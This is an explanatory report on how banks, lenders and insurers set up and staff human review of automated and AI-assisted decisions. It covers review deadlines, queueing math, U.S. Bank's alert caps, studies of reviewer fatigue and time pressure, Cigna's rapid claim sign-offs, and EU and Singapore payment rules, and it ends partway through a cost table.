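US lenders must tell a consumer their decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the consumer finance regulator, explains that an application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers. A lender missing a bank statement can ask for it or, if it can't decide without the statement, refuse the application as incomplete. An applicant who sends the statement after the lender's deadline may have to apply again.

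A lender that misses the deadline breaks the rule, but the loan isn't automatically approved. *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022*, from Consumer Compliance Outlook, includes this rule but doesn't show how many of the delays came from long review queues. Because a refusal also meets the deadline, a lender that has fallen behind can comply by refusing the cases it hasn't had time to examine properly.

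FINRA's *2330. Members' Responsibilities Regarding Deferred Variable Annuities* gives a principal seven business days to review a covered annuity sale, starting when the firm's supervisory office receives a complete and correct application. The original rule counted from the customer's signature. Firms objected that this left too little time for a thorough review, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA seeks to delay some of VA sales rule* (2008), and FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-32* announced a later starting point. Time spent correcting an application no longer counts toward the seven days, but it still lengthens the customer's wait.

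The firm may pass the customer's money to the insurer before the principal approves the sale, if the insurer agrees to keep the money separate and not to issue the contract until the sale is approved. A slow review can therefore delay a good investment without letting an unsuitable one through.

| Decision | Time for review | If nobody decides in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU instant transfer | Ten seconds | The bank rejects a payment it has flagged but can't check |
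| Suspicious Pix payment | 30 minutes by day, 60 at night | The payment settles |
| Suspicious UK payment | Up to four business days | The bank must pay or refuse |
| US consumer loan | 30 days from a complete application | The lender is in breach, and the applicant has no answer |
| US deferred variable annuity | Seven business days from a complete application | The firm is in breach, and the sale can't proceed |

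### Who loses when a case expires

Settling unreviewed payments by default loses money for fraud victims, while refusing them leaves genuine customers with missed bills and phone calls. Suppose 100 payments expire unreviewed in a day and five of them are frauds of $2,000 each. Settling them all would cost the victims $10,000. If refusing a genuine payment does $60 of harm, refusing them all would do $5,700 of harm, so refusal is the better default in this case.

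The answer changes if the genuine payments are urgent. If refusing a genuine payment does $400 of harm, perhaps because many are house deposits, refusing all 100 costs $38,000. With frauds of $2,000 each, refusing the expired payments does less harm than approving them only if more than about 3% are fraudulent when refusing a genuine payment does $60 of harm, or more than about 17% when it does $400.

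Expiry also makes it easy for a firm to overstate how much it reviews. A bank may truthfully say that it sends every payment of $10,000 or more to a reviewer, even if a third of them settle before the reviewer opens them. Evidence that a payment entered the queue therefore doesn't establish that anyone reviewed it.

### Why waits grow so quickly

Suppose six reviewers take an average of six minutes per case, so that together they can decide 60 cases an hour. How long a case waits depends mainly on their utilisation:

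utilisation = arrival rate × service time ÷ number of reviewers

The arrival rate is the number of new cases per minute, and the service time is the average number of minutes a reviewer spends on each. If 48 cases arrive an hour, or 0.8 a minute, and six reviewers spend an average of six minutes on each, utilisation is 0.8 × 6 ÷ 6, or 80%. The reviewers are free for a fifth of their time on average, but cases still wait because several may arrive together or one may take 20 minutes.

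The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how to calculate such waits for telephone exchanges in the early 20th century. His formula, now called Erlang C, assumes that cases arrive at random, that service times also vary randomly in a particular way, and that every case waits until someone is free. Let N be the number of reviewers and A the arrival rate times the service time, which is the number of reviewers the work would keep busy. The chance that a new case has to wait is

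C = X ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + X)

where X = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A). The average wait is then

C × service time ÷ (N − A)

At 48 cases an hour, A is 4.8 and C is about 52%, so the average wait is 0.52 × 6 ÷ 1.2, or about 2.6 minutes. At 57 cases an hour, A is 5.7, C is about 87% and the average wait is about 17 minutes. Cases have risen by 19%, but the wait is almost seven times as long. Most of the increase comes from the fall in spare capacity, N − A, from 1.2 reviewers to 0.3, which also means the team takes about four times as long to catch up after a busy spell.

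When more than 60 cases arrive an hour, the team cannot keep up. At 66 an hour, the backlog grows by six cases every hour for as long as that rate continues and no cases leave the queue unreviewed.

The firm can return to 80% utilisation at 57 cases an hour by cutting the time per case from six minutes to about five. Or it can hire a seventh reviewer, which brings the average wait down to about 2.4 minutes without anyone working faster. A manager who sees reviewers busy 95% of the time may think the team is efficient and miss how much one more reviewer would shorten the wait.

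A long deadline gives the firm time to notice a growing backlog. Suppose a lender's staff can decide 100 applications a day but receive 110. The backlog would reach 2,100 applications after about 210 working days, and a new application would then wait 21 working days, or roughly a month. The lender has most of a year to hire more reviewers. A payment team that can decide 60 cases an hour but receives 66 would reach a 30-minute wait in about five hours.

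### What a lower dollar threshold does to the queue

If a bank lowers its threshold from $10,000 to $8,900, reviewers might stop a few more bad payments, but this team's utilisation could rise from 80% to 95%. That estimate assumes payments are distributed by size like the cash transactions in GAO's data.

A deadline makes the effect worse. In the table, a payment settles if nobody decides it within 30 minutes, and the six reviewers take cases in order of arrival. They don't start a case that has already settled, but they finish any case they have begun. The calculation otherwise uses Erlang's assumptions about arrivals and service times.

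| Threshold | Cases an hour | Utilisation before any expire | Expire | Decided in time, per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 48 | 80% | 2% | 47 |
| $8,900 | 57 | 95% | 11% | 51 |
| $8,100 | 66 | 110% | 45% | 36 |

The first cut adds nine cases an hour but only about four timely decisions. The second cut reduces the number of timely decisions below its starting level. Once the team falls behind, the oldest case in the queue is always close to its deadline, and many payments settle before a reviewer finishes reading the case.

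The added payments are all under $10,000, but they share a queue with the large ones. At the $8,100 threshold, a $50,000 payment also has a 45% chance of settling without a decision, compared with about 2% before. A bank can protect its largest payments by reviewing them first, or it can review more payments in time by starting with the newest, which have the most time left. Either way, some other payments will reach their deadlines unreviewed.

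Even if the bank didn't change its threshold, inflation would add as many extra cases over a few years, and a fraud wave could add that many in an afternoon.

### PixSim, a simulated review queue

Zeimarani and colleagues built PixSim to study how payment rules perform when analysts have limited time. The program simulates about 1.08 million accounts and 36 million payments a month. Thieves in the simulation trick people into paying, take over accounts, ask for refunds of payments supposedly made by mistake, and replace shops' QR codes with their own. They typically make the first onward transfer three minutes after the money arrives.

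A model gives each payment a risk score, and a rule uses that score to let the payment pass, hold it for an analyst or block it. If a fraudulent payment settles and the victim reports it, the recipient's bank returns whatever is left in the account. When researchers let every payment pass, victims lost about 79% of the money stolen from them even after these returns, so most of the protection has to come before settlement.

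The researchers fitted four settings in their simulation of the recovery process to 2025 data from Brazil's central bank. With those settings fixed, the simulation returned 9.6% of the money in accepted claims, close to the actual 9.0%. It was less accurate for February to April 2026, when it returned 11.4% and the actual figure rose to 14.2%. The researchers reported this gap and did not adjust the model to remove it.

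The figures for the analysts are assumptions, because no public data was available. The standard team has six people, who take cases in order of arrival. Half of the cases take less than six minutes, but some take much longer, so the average is about seven. Of the frauds they review in time, analysts stop 85% of account takeovers, 60% of QR-code frauds, 55% of scams and 50% of false refund requests, or about 61% overall with the assumed mix of frauds. They also wrongly refuse 3% of the genuine payments they review. The assumed rates stay the same however long the queue gets, although haste may change people's judgment.

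One rule in the simulation holds every payment above a fixed risk score for an analyst to review and blocks those above a second, higher score outright. Another raises the score needed for review as the queue gets longer. Both rules use risk scores rather than dollar thresholds, although the payment amount is part of the score. Removing the amount from the score raised losses under the first rule from about 12% to 15% of the victims' money.

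| Staffing | Money lost, fixed rule | Money lost, queue-aware rule | Alerts expired, fixed rule | Alerts expired, queue-aware rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six analysts, shifts matched to arrivals | 12% | 22% | 2% | 1% |
| Same hours, spread evenly over the day | 27% | 27% | 52% | 3% |
| Three analysts, shifts matched to arrivals | 32% | 31% | 77% | 12% |

The first two rows use the same number of working hours and the same scores. When analysts are spread evenly over the day, some sit idle at night and payments expire in the afternoon. Moving their shifts to the busy hours cuts expiry under the fixed rule from 52% to 2% and more than halves the money lost. A bank can make this change without hiring anyone or choosing a new trigger.

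With a full team, the fixed rule does better partly because it blocks the most suspicious payments without using analysts' time. A similar rule without automatic blocking lost 41% of victims' money. The fixed rule's 12% therefore reflects both automatic blocking and human review.

The fixed rule doesn't send fewer alerts when the team is halved, so three analysts get enough work for nearly five and can't start about 38% of the cases. Under the same assumptions as in the threshold example, about another 40% would expire while an analyst was working on them. The total of 78% is very close to the simulation's 77%, though this simple calculation leaves out much of what PixSim includes.

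With five analysts, the fixed rule still lost less money than the queue-aware rule. With four, that advantage disappeared, but there is no clear evidence that it reversed. The queue-aware rule did better in the first ten runs, so the researchers chose a test in advance and ran ten more, which didn't confirm the result.

The total losses also don't show when each rule stops the money, which matters to an individual bank. With three analysts, the queue-aware rule stopped 40% of victims' money before it left their accounts, while the fixed rule stopped only 24%. The fixed rule made up the difference later, when it held or blocked the thieves' onward transfers. That works in PixSim because every bank in the simulated country uses the same rule, so a bank acting alone couldn't count on it.

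Expired alerts spare some genuine customers from having payments refused. Under the fixed rule, a full team and the automatic blocks together refused about 404 genuine payments in 20 days. Analysts' mistakes accounted for 361 of these. With half the team, the total fell to 127 because analysts reviewed fewer alerts.

The low losses in the first row depend on an unusually good score. With a much weaker score, victims lost 57% of their money under the fixed rule and 78% when every payment passed. In another test, the researchers raised the amount of fraud fivefold without adding analysts, and losses rose to between 37% and 59%, depending on the rule. PixSim is therefore better evidence of how staffing affects the rules' relative performance than of how much money any of them would save.

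A dollar threshold, like the fixed risk score, does not change with the length of the queue. A bank could raise the threshold from $10,000 to, say, $12,000 whenever more than 20 cases were waiting. But customers would no longer know in advance which payments a person would review, and an auditor would need a record of the threshold at every moment. A thief could also send a burst of $10,000 payments to lengthen the queue, then steal $11,500 without review.

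### U.S. Bank's alert caps

U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, kept its queue short for years by limiting how many alerts its software could raise about possible money laundering. Investigators examined the alerts after the transactions and reported any that looked suspicious to the government, so no customer was waiting for a decision and an ignored alert caused no immediate complaint.

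The bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, admitted the facts in a 2018 agreement with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. One of the bank's monitoring tools scored every transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. The bank set the tool to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, and cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. The bank also used 22 rules to detect particular patterns, and capped the alerts from the six rules that usually produced the most.

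The bank had about 30 investigators. In December 2009 its anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". Suspicious activity reports were on course to be 47% higher than in 2007, and law enforcement inquiries 123% higher, while staff had grown by 15.6%. The officer got no reply and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two more investigators. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers set off alerts for wire transfers (some may have been counted twice), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

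Staff knew the caps were causing them to miss suspicious activity because they had investigated samples of alerts just below the cut-off. In the year to November 2011, between 30% and 80% of the sampled alerts, depending on the rule, led to a suspicious activity report. That was strong evidence that the bank should lower its cut-offs, but it didn't have enough investigators to do so, and in about April 2012 it stopped the tests instead.

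The employee who wrote the minutes gave a different reason, that most of these customers would eventually rise above the cut-off. The bank's own small analysis had found that fewer than half did. He left out the staffing problem partly because he knew the bank's regulator would disapprove.

A new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the monthly quota on the scoring tool. In February 2013 the bank replaced the quota with a fixed cut-off score, chosen to keep alerts at about 500 a month. The cut-off appeared to be based on risk but was still a quota based on staffing, and an examiner could have learned this only by asking how the bank chose the score.

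The bank later reran its monitoring for the six months before it began to fix these practices, which produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*). About 9% of the extra alerts led to a report, a much lower share than in the earlier tests, which had sampled only cases just below the cut-off. A report records a suspicion and doesn't prove a crime. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) linked 1,528 late reports, covering more than $318 million of transactions, to suppressed alerts.

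According to the agreed facts, a bank should test its cut-offs, match them to its risks and assign enough staff. The case doesn't show that a bank must investigate everything its software flags. U.S. Bank instead matched its cut-offs to its staff and hid this from the regulator, whose examiner had repeatedly warned against the practice. A queue-aware rule could become a similar quota if a bank set the cut-off every day based on the queue and never counted what it missed.

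U.S. Bancorp (2018) put the total cost of settling with the authorities at $613 million, which also covered other failures, including late reports about a customer who ran an illegal lending business. The extra alerts came to about 4,000 a month. If each had taken two hours, the bank would have needed about 50 more investigators, at a cost of $5 million a year if each cost $100,000.

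## What workload and time pressure do to reviewers' decisions

A team that falls behind can shorten its queue without hiring anyone if its reviewers spend less time on each case. The reviewers may then miss more errors, which waiting times don't measure.

### Credit officers over the working day

Some evidence from finance concerns tiredness rather than haste. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) studied a large bank's decisions on companies' requests for easier terms on their loans. In March 2016 the bank's algorithm settled 68% of the requests and left the harder ones to people, much as a risk-based trigger would. The study covers 26,501 decisions by the 30 full-time officers, who averaged 46 a day and approved 40%.

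Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions in a row wears people out, and they increasingly choose whatever takes the least effort. Baer and Schnall treat refusing a request as the easy option. They estimated that a typical request had a 36% chance of approval before 11 a.m. and about a 32% chance between noon and 2 p.m. The chance recovered by 3 p.m. and dropped again after 5 p.m.

They calculated that the officers would have approved 569 more requests that month if they had decided every request as they did in the early morning. Borrowers whose requests the bank approved were more likely to repay, so they estimated that another 32 loans, worth $509,023, would have been repaid. That estimate assumes that approval itself made repayment more likely. If officers also picked borrowers who were more likely to repay for reasons the bank didn't record, the true cost was lower.

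An electronic system handed out the cases in sequence, so officers couldn't put off the difficult ones, and the hour of the decision barely predicted whether a borrower later repaid. Both facts make it less likely that officers were getting harder cases around lunchtime. The bank had no record of when officers took breaks, so Baer and Schnall couldn't link the afternoon recovery to rest.

Financial analysts may show a similar pattern. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 386,924 forecasts in which analysts became less accurate and more inclined to follow other analysts as they issued more forecasts in a day.

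A stricter test in healthcare found no evidence of decision fatigue. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line, who rate how urgently callers need care. When shifts overlap, the system assigns calls more or less at random between nurses who have worked for hours and those who have just arrived, so differences in their ratings should come from the hours worked. The researchers predicted, in a plan registered beforehand, that tired nurses would fall back on their own most common rating and would rate calls as more urgent. In each main test, the results were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if the prediction was right.

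Baer and Schnall compared decisions made at different times of day. Andersson and colleagues avoided doing so because different kinds of patients call at different hours. The way Baer and Schnall's bank assigned cases partly answers that objection, and a bank could address more of it by copying the Swedish design. The credit officers typically started work between 8 and 10 a.m., so a bank with similar start times could compare early and late starters on the cases they decide between 11 a.m. and noon. Without such a test, a bank has weak grounds for changing its review rules by time of day.

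### When examiners get less time

There is stronger evidence that people decide differently when they have less time per case, but the best of it comes from outside finance. US patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. They must give reasons for rejecting an application but essentially none for granting a patent.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used the fact that each promotion cuts a patent examiner's time per application by roughly 10% to 15%. For applications in artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade they studied to 23.4 at the highest. They tracked about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. As an examiner rose from the lowest grade to the highest, her grant rate increased by 10 to 19 percentage points,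 depending on how they adjusted for experience. She also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work.

Easier applications probably don't explain the higher grant rates, because supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field. Frakes and Wasserman also compared each examiner's grant rates at different grades, which removes lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners. They could separate the effect of promotion from that of experience because examiners reach a given grade after different numbers of years. The last two promotions also let examiners sign off more of their own work, but grant rates rose at the earlier promotions too, which didn't change that authority.

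The additional patents seem to have been of lower quality. After these promotions, inventions that received a US patent were less likely to also receive patents from the European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application.

A loan officer who must justify an override but can accept a recommendation with one click is in much the same position as the patent examiner. The size of the effect may be quite different for someone who has six minutes instead of 19 hours, but the direction is more likely to carry over, with time pressure pushing the reviewer toward the easiest choice. This helps applicants at the patent office, but it hurts loan applicants when the AI recommends refusal and the officer has no time to disagree.

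Workload affects how fast hospital staff work as well as what they decide. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, found that porters moved patients about 3% faster when their workload rose by 20%. In a heart and chest surgery unit, a 10% rise in load was associated with stays about two days shorter. After a long busy period, both the porters and the surgery unit slowed down. In the surgery unit, a 10% increase in overwork was associated with a 2% increase in the likelihood of death.

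Sicker patients could produce the same pattern, so Kc and Terwiesch adjusted for age, medical conditions, type of operation and a standard score of surgical risk. Porters can't shorten a journey by leaving it unfinished, as a ward can shorten a stay by sending a patient home early, so their faster journeys suggest that staff really did work faster. A later hospital study, *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, found that beyond a certain occupancy staff could no longer compensate by working harder, and stays became longer again.

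The usual queue formulas assume that reviewers work at a steady average pace. If reviewers behave like hospital staff, they will speed up when the queue grows but slow down if the pressure lasts. A bank that tests a lower dollar threshold for a week might therefore overestimate how many cases its team can handle after a month.

### More reviews, less money saved

Extra cases can reduce the total savings from review even when none of them expires. For example, an analyst might review 48 payments in an eight-hour day, at ten minutes each. If the payments average $20,000, 1% of them are wrong and she catches 60% of the errors, she prevents an average of $5,760 of losses a day.

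The bank then lowers its dollar threshold, which adds 48 payments averaging $6,000, and she has five minutes for each case.

| Catch rate after the change | Losses prevented per day |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | $7,488 |
| 50% | $6,240 |
| 40% | $4,992 |

The extra small payments leave her less time for the large ones. If her catch rate drops below about 46%, the bank loses more money than it did before it lowered the threshold. Its reports would still look better, because she reviews twice as many payments and finishes all of them on time.

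### Speed targets

A firm can also create time pressure by how it measures staff. The American health insurer Cigna employs doctors to decide whether it will pay for treatment, often after a nurse has prepared the case. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*, obtained the company's monthly dashboards from early 2022, which listed a "handle time" of four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took. Debby Day, who worked there until 2022, said it was the most they were supposed to take.

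The dashboards also gave each doctor a score. The reporters could reproduce 87% of the scores exactly with a simple formula:

score = number of cases × time allotted per case ÷ time worked

A doctor who spends six minutes on each case allotted four minutes scores 67%. Day's managers told her to reach 70%, which would allow her about 5.7 minutes per case. She said she often found mistakes in the files, including one where a nurse had recorded a request for an ultrasound of an injured hip as a request for one of the neck. Under this formula, the time she spent correcting such mistakes could only lower her score.

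Day said colleagues kept up by refusing requests, because the nurses had already drafted the wording for a refusal. Cigna replied that approving everything would be far quicker, that it forbids doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, and that doctors' pay doesn't depend on refusals or how long they spend on each case. It also said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate but didn't explain how. The two sides disagree about whether approving or refusing was faster, which determines whom a speed target favours.

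Accepting an AI recommendation is usually faster than overriding it, so a quota can limit how many errors a reviewer corrects, however alert she is. Suppose accepting takes two minutes, while an override takes 15 because she has to phone the customer and write down her reasons. In a 400-minute working day with a quota of 180 cases, accepting everything takes 360 minutes. That leaves 40 minutes, enough for three overrides at 13 extra minutes each. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, she sees nine errors and has time to correct only three. With a quota of 120 cases, she would see six errors and have time for 12 overrides.

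The bank could give overrides a separate time allowance so that they no longer count against the reviewer. It should then check that she doesn't start changing correct recommendations, because she would get the allowance whether or not an override was right.

### Sign-off in 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported on PxDx, a process at another part of Cigna in which software checked whether a test or treatment matched the patient's diagnosis. When it didn't match, a doctor signed the refusal to pay. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

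At that speed, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours. Spending four minutes on each would have taken 20,000 hours, the full-time work of about 60 doctors over the two months. Former employees said that nobody opened the patient's file, so the doctors weren't judging individual cases, even hurriedly.

The small amounts involved help to explain why. Former employees said that the claims were typically for a few hundred dollars, and that refusing one in the ordinary way could cost as much. Cigna had therefore paid many small claims without review. Software made it cheap to find claims to refuse, but many states still required a doctor to review a refusal on medical grounds. A firm in that position saves money by keeping the review as brief as it can. A decision-type trigger with no minimum sum creates the same incentive for companies that make small loans.

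Cigna (2023) answered that PxDx was simple matching software, not AI or an algorithm, and was used only after treatment, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna said that the software paid most of these claims automatically, that refusals made up less than 1% of all its claims, and that most patients paid nothing extra. It also told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors could refuse claims without examining them.

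A quick refusal can still be correct, and ProPublica didn't measure how many were wrong. It described one patient whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

Customers sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors used the software and so complied with its health plans, which require a medical director to decide what is medically necessary. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He allowed part of the suit to continue without ruling on whether the allegations were true. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the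 Eastern District of California shows that the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026 and that the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

### When errors are rare

Reviewers see fewer errors when the AI system is more accurate. If an officer reviews 46 cases a day and 2% of the recommendations are wrong, she sees about one error a day. If 0.1% are wrong, she sees one about every 22 working days. At the lower rate, she gets little practice at spotting errors, and she is almost always right to expect that the next case will be fine. People who look for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, tend to miss a larger share of them than people who see such targets often. Attention also tends to fade during long, repetitive work, a pattern called the vigilance decrement, as Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) note in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained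 Optimisation*.

The more accurate system is still much safer overall, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. In 10,000 cases with a 2% error rate, reviewers who catch 60% of errors leave 80 uncorrected. With a 0.1% error rate, there are only ten errors, and reviewers who catch 30% of them leave seven. But at $12 per review, each corrected error costs $1,000 in the first case and $40,000 in the second, so a bank whose AI improves this much should probably raise its dollar threshold.

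The bank can keep reviewers alert by regularly planting errors in the cases they review. If one case in every 50 contains a planted error, these cases take up 2% of reviewers' time, and each reviewer has about one planted error a day to find. The bank can tell reviewers immediately whether they found it. A short test is less useful because reviewers who come across several errors in an afternoon will be looking for the next one, so their catch rate may be higher than in an ordinary month.

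AI agents that ask their users for permission can create the same problem. If an agent asks 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user sees a harmful request about every five days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. A firm could let the agent read files and draft messages without asking, and have it ask only before payments and other actions that are hard to undo. Each request would then be more likely to deserve attention.

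### Assigning cases to tired reviewers

Most systems that learn to defer treat a reviewer's accuracy as constant. Zhang and colleagues' method, FALCON, takes into account how many cases she has already handled. They assume that she improves briefly as she warms up and then declines along a curve:

accuracy = b + (a − b) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Here a is her best accuracy and b her worst, n is the number of cases she has reviewed, m is the number of cases after which half of the decline has happened, and k sets how steep the decline is. In one of their examples, a is 95%, b is 50% and k is 0.09. If m is 50, her accuracy is about 92% after 20 cases, 73% after 50 and 53% after 80.

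FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to pass to a human reviewer, within limits on how many the reviewer may receive. It has to plan ahead because passing the reviewer an easy case now makes them less accurate on a hard one later. FALCON was more accurate than the other deferral methods tested, whatever share of the cases went to people.

All the cases were images of things such as tissue samples and everyday objects, and the tired reviewers were simulated. The tests show that planning for fatigue helps if people tire in the assumed way. If real reviewers behave more like the Swedish nurses, the program would withhold cases they could have handled. Zeimarani and colleagues cite FALCON in their work on Pix fraud and add that it has no decision deadline and no irreversible actions, both of which matter a great deal in instant payments.

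Even without the program, if one more review makes a reviewer less careful afterwards, the resulting loss should be included in the cost of the review, c. Suppose an extra case lowers a reviewer's catch rate by 0.2 percentage points on the 60 cases she has left that day, each with an expected loss of $50. That adds 0.002 × 60 × $50, or $6, to the cost of a $12 review, making it $18. At a 60% catch rate, a case is then worth reviewing only if its expected loss is more than $30, instead of $20.

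A bank would have to measure that decline itself, because none of these studies recorded how the share of wrong AI recommendations that reviewers catch changes with the time available. Baer and Schnall's officers and the patent examiners made their own decisions rather than reviewing an AI's, the hospital staff were treating patients, and FALCON's reviewers were simulated.

A bank could test the effect of time pressure by giving randomly chosen reviewers three minutes a case and the others six, and planting 400 errors in each group's work. If the true catch rates were 50% and 60%, the bank would have about a four in five chance of detecting the difference. It should also count how many correct recommendations each group changes, since reviewers with more time have more opportunity to do this.

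## Rules that combine amount, risk and decision type

Each trigger for human review misses errors that another would flag. A $10,000 threshold misses three payments of $9,000 to the same scammer, and a risk score may miss a $50,000 theft disguised as a routine payment. A bank can combine triggers to close these gaps, but each added trigger takes up more of reviewers' time. Payment rules in the EU and Singapore already combine the amount with other facts, although neither requires an employee to look at the payment.

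### The EU's fraud-rate tiers

In the EU, payment providers with lower fraud rates may process larger online payments without strong customer authentication, which requires payers to prove who they are in at least two ways, such as a password and a fingerprint. Under the rules in *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a provider may skip this check for low-risk online payments of up to €100, €250 or €500. For each amount, the provider's fraud rate must be at or below a limit in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017).

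| Payments up to | Fraud limit for cards | Fraud limit for credit transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent online payments over 90 days divided by the value of all online payments of the same type. Fraudulent payments count even if the provider later recovers the money. If a provider handles €100 million of online card payments in that time and €50,000 of them are fraudulent, its rate is 0.05%. The European Banking Authority explains that a provider needs a rate of 0.06% or less to use the €250 tier for cards, so this provider may skip the check for payments up to €250 but not up to €500.

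The limits work much like a cap on p × L, the chance of error times the loss. Multiplying each card limit by the largest payment it allows gives 13 cents at €100, 15 cents at €250 and 5 cents at €500. For transfers, the results range from 1.5 to 2.5 cents. Because p is the provider's average over all its payments, the provider must also score each payment separately. It can't skip the check if, for example, it detects malware, unusual spending or a payee in a high-risk location.

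If the provider's fraud rises to €70,000, its rate becomes 0.07%. The provider must immediately report this to the regulator and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above 0.06%, it loses the €250 tier but keeps the €100 one. It can return to the higher tier after one quarter at or below the limit. Auditors check the calculation. The rule rewards good performance, but it is slow, because a provider can exceed its limit for about six months before it loses anything.

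The check also relies on the customer rather than a reviewer, and customers can't stop a fraud they don't recognise. In The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026), a payments consultant estimates that about 70% of credit transfer fraud involves customers whom a criminal has tricked into authorising the payment. Those customers pass the check. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* points out that a customer might also authenticate only once, when setting up an AI agent that then chooses what to buy and pays for it.

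The EU's new Payment Services Regulation may change the tiers. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and that most of the package would apply from late 2028 or 2029. The authentication articles in the Council of the EU's compromise text contain no euro tiers. Instead, the European Banking Authority would draft new exemptions within a year of the law's entry into force, based on one or more of four criteria: the risk of fraud, the amount or recurrence of the payment, the channel, and whether the payer is a consumer. The amount could therefore remain as important as it is now or become much less so.

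### Singapore's limit on draining an account

Singapore's largest retail banks use a threshold that depends on the account balance. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) describes the rule, which covers current and savings accounts with at least S$50,000. When a digital payment would bring the total leaving the account within 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank either rejects the payment or holds it for 24 hours. It does the same with every later payment, apart from exempt ones such as standing instructions and many bill payments.

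Suppose a customer with S$60,000 sends S$12,000 three times in an afternoon. The first two transfers take 40% of the balance and go through. The third would bring the total to 60%, so the bank stops it. A plain S$30,000 per-transfer threshold would allow all three. The earlier measure of harm counts how many times a loss halves someone's savings. By that measure, the Singapore rule applies at about one halving if the account holds all of the customer's savings.

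The S$50,000 minimum leaves out the people for whom a small loss may do the most harm. A scammer could empty an account of S$40,000 without triggering the rule, though the bank's other fraud checks might still stop the payments. But without a minimum, the rule would stop many ordinary payments. Someone with S$2,500 in their account after payday who pays S$1,300 in rent by ordinary transfer would have to wait a day every month for the payment to go through.

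Nobody at the bank has to review a held payment. The bank releases it automatically after 24 hours unless the customer cancels it. The delay therefore protects people who recognise the scam within a day, but not those who still believe the scammer. It also inconveniences genuine customers, who cannot opt out, according to OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*. Fintech News Singapore reports that the hold applies even when customers move money to their own accounts at other banks, because a bank can't verify who owns an account elsewhere.

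### Building one rule for a bank

Suppose a bank makes about 10,000 decisions a day with AI. It has the six reviewers from the queue example, who can comfortably handle 384 cases in an eight-hour day. A plain $10,000 threshold would use all of that capacity, because the bank has 384 payments a day of $10,000 or more. Each review costs $12, and reviewers catch 60% of errors.

The bank could begin with a higher threshold of $25,000 and review every payment at or above this ceiling. If payment sizes follow the pattern in the US cash reports, about a quarter of the payments above $10,000 are also above $25,000, so this takes 96 reviews. The ceiling protects the bank when its risk score is badly wrong. Reviewing a $25,000 payment covers its cost if at least one in 1,250 such payments is wrong.

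Below the ceiling, a risk trigger selects payments whose expected loss, p × L, exceeds $20, including the $900 payment to a suspicious new payee. It also meets the FSB's call for risk-based triggers.

The bank then lists the decisions that a person must review whatever the sum. These might include account freezes, loan refusals that the applicant disputes, and recommendations to buy hard-to-sell investments. A freeze has to take effect at once to stop a thief, so a reviewer would confirm or lift it afterward, within two hours.

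To deal with splitting, the bank adds up payments to the same payee over seven days and reviews any payment that takes the total to $25,000. A thief with several receiving accounts could avoid this limit, so the bank may also need a cap on the total leaving the payer's account, as in Singapore. A patient thief could also avoid the seven-day limit by sending $24,000 every eight days. The EU's rules for small online payments use limits that don't reset with time. A provider may skip authentication for payments of up to €30 until those made since the last check add up to €100 or number five, depending on which limit it uses. A bank that copied this approach would catch patient thieves but would also keep reviewing payments to regular suppliers.

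Finally, the bank reviews a random 1% of everything else to look for faults that none of the other parts would reveal. It could weight the sample by dollar value, as auditors do.

| Part of the rule | Extra reviews a day | Cost a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling of $25,000 | 96 | $1,152 |
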